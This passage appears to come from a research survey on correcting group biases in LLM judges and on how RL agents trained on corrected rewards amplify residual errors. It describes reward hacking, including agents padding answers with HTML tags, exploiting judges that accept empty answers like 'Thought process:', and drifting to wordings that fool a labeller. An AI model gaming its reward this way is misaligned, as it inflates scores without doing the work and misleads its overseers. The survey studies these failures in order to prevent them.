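*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trains both prompted judges and reward models, and tests for twelve biases, including race and gender. It reports that training reduces bias and preserves most of the judges' general ability. However, the race and gender cues appear in the answers that the judge grades for quality, so the result doesn't show that training makes a judge value people's lives equally.

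### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known direct comparison of these methods. It measures how well each method gets a model to include a given concept, such as baseball, in its answers. Another language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any grade is 0. On two Gemma-2 models, prompting beat every other method, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

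Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose sparse-autoencoder features by how well they matched the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, and set the strength separately for each feature. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights, but worse than prompting. The comparison gave steering an advantage, because it included only concepts for which they had found a promising feature. Developers who want to correct a judge's valuation of one group can't switch to another group that has a better feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

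How researchers obtain the vector seems to matter a great deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested several kinds of direction extracted from activations on 500 AxBench concepts. Depending on the kind, they scored above zero on 76 to 132 concepts, compared with 435 for trained vectors and 446 for LoRA. The trained vectors are added to the model in the same way, one at each layer, so the weakness more likely lies in the extracted directions than in the practice of adding vectors. Developers could train vectors for a welfare judge without changing its weights, but they would then need a training run and examples of the desired judgments, which are the main burdens of fine-tuning.

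*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the most favourable result for steering. Its method imitates a prompt's effect on the activations and sets a separate strength for each token. The method compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting remained stronger on IFEval, which tests how well models follow more complex instructions, because steering along one direction couldn't represent everything in the instructions.

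AxBench scores a model higher for mentioning a topic, so these rankings don't show which method would bring a judge's exchange rate closest to a target. Steering along a single direction may be enough to lower the value a judge places on one group's lives. A rule such as "count lives equally, but give more weight to people with more years left" is closer to the complex instructions, and a prompt might express it better.

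## What happens when an agent is trained on the corrected reward?

The tests in the previous section used texts that weren't written to raise a judge's score, but an agent in training is rewarded for plans that the judge scores highly. Training can turn a small error in the corrected judge into a strong preference in the agent, and it can move the agent towards plans for which the correction doesn't work.

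### How training enlarges a small error

The enlargement follows from the exponential formula in the first section, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let p and p₀ again be a response's probability after and before training, and r its reward. When the training objective is at its maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise it, which requires

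r − β(ln(p/p₀) + 1) = c

with the same constant c for every response. Solving for p gives the rule that p is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) links it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory by Todorov in 2007.

Now suppose two plans are equally good under the target rate, but the corrected judge scores one of them higher by ε. Dividing one probability by the other gives

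odds after training = odds before training × exp(ε/β)

If scores rise by 1 for each unit of ln N, where N is the number of lives saved, ε is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the judge's exchange rate to the target rate. If the target is one for one and a correction lowers the judge's rate from 5 A lives per B life to 1.22, ε falls from 1.6 to 0.2. The table shows the odds that a fully trained agent that started with no preference picks the plan for B when both plans save the same number of people. The last column shows the odds that it picks the plan that saves twice as many people when both plans help the same group.

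| β | Equal plans, uncorrected judge (5:1) | Equal plans, corrected judge (1.22:1) | Plan that saves twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 2.7 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 million | 7.4 | 1,024 |
| 0.05 | 95 trillion | 55 | 1 million |

The correction helps a lot, but an agent trained on the corrected scores with β = 0.1 still picks group B in 88% of ties, and with β = 0.05 it does so in 98%. This happens at a rate of 1.22, which someone reading the judge's scores would probably call close to equal. Raising β weakens the preference but also makes the agent less responsive to the number of lives. Keeping the odds in a tie below 1.5 requires a β of about 0.5, and one time in five the agent then passes up the plan that saves twice as many people.

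These odds measure how consistently the agent favours B, not how much it would sacrifice for B. An agent with no initial preference is equally likely to pick either plan when their scores are equal, so its exchange rate is 1.22 whatever β is. Even at β = 0.05, it would favour saving 130 A lives over 100 B lives by about 3.5 to 1. The damage therefore depends on how often the agent faces near-ties. If a charity's programmes in two countries are about equally effective, an agent with a small β would send nearly all the money to one of them.

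Without a KL penalty, even a tiny error in the reward determines which of several equally good answers the agent gives once training has converged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates this pressure towards the higher-scoring answer, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small values of β, where any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting agent. In the model of noisy rewards in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), even a tiny β prevents a total collapse into bad answers, but the agent can end up arbitrarily close to total collapse as β shrinks.

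### Errors that average out to zero

A correction that is right on average can still be wrong about particular plans. It might score some descriptions of B outcomes too high and others too low by about the same amount. These errors don't cancel out in training, because the judge makes the same error every time it reads the same wording, and the agent can learn which wordings get scores that are too high.

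The formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the judge scores A plans exactly, while its errors on B plans follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Training then multiplies the agent's odds of helping B by

exp(s² / 2β²)

With s = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this is 7.4, the same as for a constant error of 0.2. With β = 0.05, it is about 3,000. Real figures would be lower because the calculation assumes the agent can find plans far out on the curve. Still, a group can gain an advantage just because the judge's scores for it are less reliable. Developers who report only the average exchange rate after a correction would miss this.

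### Rescaling the reward

Lamparth and colleagues pointed out that stretching the reward scale has the same effect as lowering β. A remap can stretch the scale without anyone noticing. For example, developers can reward either the logarithm of the number of lives or the number itself without changing the exchange rate. Suppose the corrected judge counts 100 B lives as 122. The error is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale but 22 on the scale of lives. With β = 0.1, an error of 22 makes the agent choose B in virtually every tie.

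Steering can also change the scale of a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues, whose length-calibration test was described earlier, developed a correction that erases the average difference between answers with and without a trait at the model's last layer. When they removed directions for length, answer position and hedging from one Skywork reward model, the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers fell from 20.2 to 5.0. In three other models the gap shrank by between 10% and 48%. Average accuracy across all five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

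The researchers regard the narrower gap as a sign that they removed spurious differences. The narrower gap also means that an agent trained on the corrected Skywork model with the same β would face a penalty about four times as strong relative to the reward. If that agent exploited its reward less, the weaker optimisation alone might explain it. A fair comparison would adjust β until both judges gave the same odds for a choice the correction shouldn't affect, such as 100 lives against 10 in one group.

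Group relative policy optimisation rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so multiplying every reward by the same constant has no effect. This rescaling also makes a small error matter most when the plans in a group are otherwise almost equal. As the agent learns to write good plans, their scores will probably become more alike, so the same error could have its strongest influence late in training.

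### Plans that the correction was never fitted to

An agent that picks from a fixed list of options can only exploit errors in the scores of those options. An agent that writes its own plans can also produce texts unlike those the developers used to fit the correction.

Suppose a remap works perfectly whenever the labeller identifies the group, but one way of describing a B plan makes the labeller mistake it for an A plan. The starting agent uses that wording in one plan out of a thousand. In the running example, a plan that saves 10 B lives should score 2.30 after remapping, but with the wrong label it keeps its original score of 3.44. When β is 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the misleading wording by about 89,000, and the trained agent uses it in 99% of such plans. When β is 0.2, it uses it in 23%. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes any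 higher-scoring wording more common. A test on plans written before training would probably have missed the problem.

The same kind of error can occur with numbers. A plan that "could reach up to 10,000 people" may help only 100, and a remap that uses the larger figure adds to the judge's own overestimate.

Steering applied only to the words about B fails in a similar way if the plan never clearly mentions B. It can also fail when the plan does mention B but the judge responds differently to the steering. In the earlier illustration, a strength of −4 with a sensitivity of 0.4 closed a gap of 1.6. If the sensitivity is only 0.3 for the plans the agent learns to write, a gap of 0.4 remains, and the agent favours B in ties by 55 to 1 when β is 0.1.

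Fein and colleagues provide some evidence that editing a reward model can leave biases for an agent to exploit. They trained a classifier to detect verbose answers from a reward model's activations, removed one direction from the activations, and trained the classifier again. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in one model. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so that model could still respond to length through other directions.

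They also list fairness among the biases they expect to resist this kind of correction. They didn't test it, but they did test agreement with the user. In one model, removing the direction for agreement cut its acceptance of users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions. It also cut acceptance of correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. If group preference is mixed up with useful information in the same way, developers may have to choose between a large remaining error and a judge that knows too little about the group.

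Models trained against a monitor of their own activations may learn to evade it, but here the activations belong to the judge, so the agent can influence them only through what it writes.

### What happens to agents trained against judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of overoptimisation in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised agents against the imitations. The large model's score for the agents' answers rose at first and then fell, while the imitations' scores kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with the curve

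d × (k₁ − k₂ ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting agent, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. At a given distance from the starting agent, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score, so it acted much like stopping early.

Agents trained against prompted judges show the same pattern. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small judge, which was given the correct answers, to mark school mathematics answers from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, the judge's marks rose sharply while accuracy on the test questions peaked early. The agent had begun to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Optimisation against a judge can go wrong even when no weights change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge gave high marks for certain keywords, and a prompt optimiser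 rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a rigid preamble full of them.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's flaws an agent would exploit. Their agent, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a judge that compared its answers with the correct ones, and there was no KL penalty. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 such patterns, and how often the agent wrote them before training. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step to get a pattern's "exposure". For example, a pattern that the agent writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step.

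On its own, the agent wrote these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on examples. In 12 of the main runs, the trained agent came to exploit at least one pattern, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified this pattern in six of those runs, and the agent's own habits alone in two. Exposure also identified the right pattern in all six further runs, which had only two planted patterns each.

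A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not indicate whether agents would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet on hard problems, agents exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one of three.

Difficulty also mattered, since agents exploited the judges only on hard problems. Under the group normalisation that Lyu and colleagues used, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight accepted, but about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. An undeserved reward therefore has the most effect on training when the agent rarely earns a deserved one. A welfare agent could face a similar situation if most of its honest plans score badly.

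Applying these results to welfare judges is an inference, since the experiments involved planted patterns, a small agent and problems with a correct answer. But the idea of exposure carries over naturally to a corrected judge. Wording that always fools the labeller and appears in one plan out of 10,000 is a less immediate danger than wording that fools it a tenth of the time and appears in one plan out of 20. To find such cases, developers would have to test the correction on plans that the starting agent writes, as well as on a tidy test set.

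Exposure predicts only which error appears first. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the first by the end of training. This is consistent with the exponential formula, in which the size of the reward matters more as the penalty weakens. A rare error with a large reward may simply take longer to appear.

### Agents trained on corrected rewards

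*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on steering. Its method changes the activations of selected neurons in a reward model as it scores an answer, without changing the weights. The researchers used the corrected scores to label pairs of answers, then trained Gemma 2 on those pairs with direct preference optimisation. They repeated this with the original scores and with two methods that adjust scores after the reward model has produced them. The table shows how much longer or shorter the agent's answers became on a standard set of test questions, calculated from the published averages.

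| Reward used to label the pairs | Change in length, first reward model | Change in length, second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +16% | +22% |
| Neurons changed during scoring | +14% | +22% |
| Penalty on length | −10% | +2% |
| Length trend subtracted from scores | +9% | −3% |

The paper's method of editing neurons hardly changed what the agent learned about length. With the second reward model, almost all of the extra length remained. The table shows that an edit inside a reward model can have very little effect on an agent trained on it, and that corrections to finished scores can have more. It doesn't show which agent was best, because some of the extra length could be useful detail. The paper concludes that its method edits only the necessary neurons and so avoids the overcorrection that a length penalty can cause, which may still be true.

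Direct preference optimisation is also a mild test of the correction. The judge never scores the agent's new answers, so the agent can't search for texts on which the correction fails. The gains Huang and colleagues got from training on length-corrected scores have the same limitation.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more demanding design, in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training. It edits the reward head, the final step that turns a reward model's last activations into a score. If the head is a weighted sum, removing a direction from its weights gives the same scores as removing that direction from the activations, so the design also works for steering at the last layer. The researchers train two small agents with the original head and with the edited one, keeping the starting weights, prompts, KL penalty and schedule the same. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 rates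 the quality of answers to 100 new prompts and separately checks them for wordiness, unsupported confidence and flattery. Claude isn't used in training, so the agents had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

Fein and colleagues tested their own correction in the same best-of-64 experiment as length calibration, without training an agent. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On a set of math problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The length-adjusted win rate on open-ended questions improved for four of the five reward models. Choosing from 64 answers puts a fixed and fairly small amount of pressure on the reward, because the model that writes the answers never adapts to the judge.

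*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds a judge by steering. The method averages activations from up to 130 labelled examples and inserts the averages into selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes". The paper also introduces a benchmark, PreferenceHack, to test resistance to reward hacking. It pairs correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini made longer, more structured or more upbeat.

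| Judge | Length | Format | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, prompted | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, steered | 49.2% | 79.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |

The percentages show how often each judge preferred the correct answer. Steering produced large gains, though LLaVA still did no better than chance on length. But the benchmark doesn't show whether the steered judges would remain reliable when an agent is trained on them. Each test set contains 920 fixed pairs, and the judge learns from 80 more that the researchers made in the same way. In the length test, the correct answer is a concise human summary and the wrong one is deliberately tedious, so a judge that had only learned to prefer short answers would score close to 100%.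 An agent trained on such a judge could exploit that preference by leaving out necessary details. Adding pairs in which the longer answer is correct would reveal this overcorrection, but finding exploits that nobody thought of requires an agent that responds to the judge.

Sun and colleagues' formatting experiments also used fixed pairs. None of these studies trained an agent on judgments of people's welfare or on scores remapped separately for each group, so they don't show what exchange rate an agent would end up with.

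### Bounded rewards

Another approach limits how much reward the agent can gain by pushing a score higher. *Transforming and Combining Rewards* (2024) proposed replacing a reward r with ln σ(r − r₀), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and r₀ is the reward of a reference answer. The agent then gains a lot by improving a poor answer and little by improving one already far above the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommended a similar curve, σ(r − r₀), which is bounded above and below.

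For a judge that scores N lives as ln N, the first transformation has a simple form. If the reference plan saves 100 lives, the new reward is

ln(N / (N + 100))

The table applies it to the corrected judge that counts one B life as 1.22 A lives, with β at 0.05.

| Lives saved | Odds of choosing B when both plans save this many | Odds of choosing a plan that saves twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 184,000 |
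| 100 | 6.7 | 315 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Any number, without the transformation | 55 | 1 million |

The transformation greatly reduces the agent's preference for B when the numbers are large, but it also makes the agent nearly indifferent between saving 1,000 people and 2,000. The exchange rate stays at 1.22 throughout. In effect, bounding a reward raises β for outcomes that already score well. This can protect against a plan that earns an absurdly high score through misleading wording, as long as ordinary good plans already score near the top of the curve. Fein and colleagues similarly note that bounded transformations regulate a reward as a whole but can't remove a particular bias.

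Developers who bound the reward should do so after applying each group's remap. If they bound it first, the reward no longer follows the curves they fitted, and large differences in welfare may already have shrunk to differences too small to measure.

### Remedies during training

If the correction fails because the agent's plans have changed, developers can pause training at intervals to refit it. They would collect the agent's current plans, measure the corrected judge's exchange rate on them, and adjust the remap or the steering strength. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, a method that updates the reward model and the agent together for a similar reason. The survey also warns that every component added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit. In a remap, the labeller is one such component.

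How often to refit depends on how fast an agent learns to exploit an error. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the agent began exploiting a pattern after being rewarded for it between 234 and 804 times. An error that is rewarded ten times per step could therefore take hold within tens of steps, and a check every few hundred steps would come too late. Refitting may also just shift the agent to another error. When the researchers used a rule to block one pattern in four of their runs, the agent exploited a different one each time. In three of the four, it was the pattern that exposure had predicted.

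The checks also need enough data. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 software projects, but its agreement on the full set of 54 was only 51.9%. A correction refitted to a few dozen recent plans could likewise work on those plans and fail on others.

*IR³* (2026) proposes more automatic controls for an agent that has already learned to exploit its reward. It estimates which part of the reward comes from exploitation, then retrains the agent with that part removed or explicitly penalized. In another version, the penalty rises when the exploited part exceeds a ceiling and falls when it drops below. A welfare version could apply this ceiling to the gap between the agent's exchange rate and the target rate. This would require measuring the gap correctly on the agent's current plans, which is also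 the problem with refitting.

Stopping early limits how far an error can grow. In the simplest mathematical model of training without a penalty, each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. After t steps, an error of ε has multiplied the odds by exp(ηtε). Stopping at step t has the same effect as a penalty with β = 1/(ηt), which fits what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found. Like the penalty, stopping early also limits how much the agent learns about real differences in welfare. To know when to stop, developers need a measure of welfare that doesn't come from the judge, because the judge's score may still be rising at that point.

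A stronger KL penalty has a less obvious drawback. It also preserves any group preferences that the starting agent has. Suppose that before training the agent picks the B plan k times as often as the A plan, whatever the numbers. If the corrected judge's exchange rate is R, the trained agent's rate is

R × k^β

With R = 1.22 and k = 3, this gives 1.36 A lives per B life when β is 0.1, and 3.66 when β is 1. A weak penalty makes the agent follow the judge's errors more consistently, while a strong one preserves the agent's own errors. Developers should therefore measure the starting agent's exchange rate before choosing β.

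Gradient regularisation is an alternative that discourages the agent from settling where small changes to its weights would change the reward sharply. In the experiment with mathematics answers, both this method and a KL penalty prevented most of the exploitation, and gradient regularisation gave better final accuracy. It also allowed a weaker judge to match the results of a stronger one. But it would not help against an exploit in a flat region, where small weight changes barely affect the reward, and according to the paper it could even cause reward hacking in such cases. A judge's steady preference for one group might well be an error of that type.

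Averaging the scores of several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If four judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their average is 0.1. When β is 0.1, the formula for errors that average out to zero then gives extra odds of about 1.6 for the less reliably scored group, down from 7.4. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Averaging would not reduce a shared preference for group B, so developers would need to correct each judge separately first.

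*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) changes the judge's input. Two copies of the agent debate, and a weaker model judges who won, which determines the reward. The judge's weights stay fixed, and the researchers count a decline in its accuracy over training as reward hacking. With a welfare judge, the opposing copy might point out that a vaguely described clinic serves group B, or that a plan's numbers are inflated. It would have less reason to point out the judge's preference for one group if both copies could exploit it, and the judge might not act on the argument anyway.

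### An experiment that would measure the agent's exchange rate

The design of *BiasReducer* could be adapted to this question with a few changes. Researchers would train copies of the same agent with the same tasks and schedule, and vary only the reward:

- the uncorrected judge
- the judge with a separate remap for each group
- the judge steered on the words about group B
- the judge steered equally hard in a random direction
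- a reward calculated directly from the true number of lives at the target rate

The last arm would show how well the agent can learn when the reward has no error. The random direction would test whether any benefit of steering comes just from disturbing the judge. Before training, the researchers would set β separately for each arm so that 100 lives against 10 in a single group gave the same odds in every arm. They would also repeat each arm with several values of β and at least three random seeds.

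The outcome should be measured without another language model, since that model could share the judge's preferences. A simulated aid budget would do this by counting how many people in each group a plan actually helps. The agent would see that count only in the last arm. Each arm's score would be the total welfare its plans produce at the target rate.

At the start and after, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 training steps, the researchers would also offer the agent choices between known numbers of lives in the two groups. They could fit

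log-odds of choosing B = m × (ln N_B − ln N_A + g)

where exp(g) is the agent's exchange rate in A lives per B life, and m measures how consistently it acts on that rate. If the slopes for the two groups still differ after the correction, g will vary with the number of lives, so the choices should cover a wide range. If training only amplifies the judge's remaining error, m will rise while g settles near the value measured from the judge. If g keeps moving away from that value, either the agent is picking up something other than the judge's valuation of the two groups, or it has found plans on which the correction fails.

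Half of the agents in each arm could choose from a fixed menu of plans, and the other half could write their own. Agents that choose from a menu can't invent misleading descriptions, so a larger drift in g among the agents that write their own plans would suggest that they were exploiting the judge. To confirm this, the researchers would use the simulation's records to label the groups and numbers in those agents' plans at each checkpoint, then measure the corrected judge's exchange rate on the plans again.
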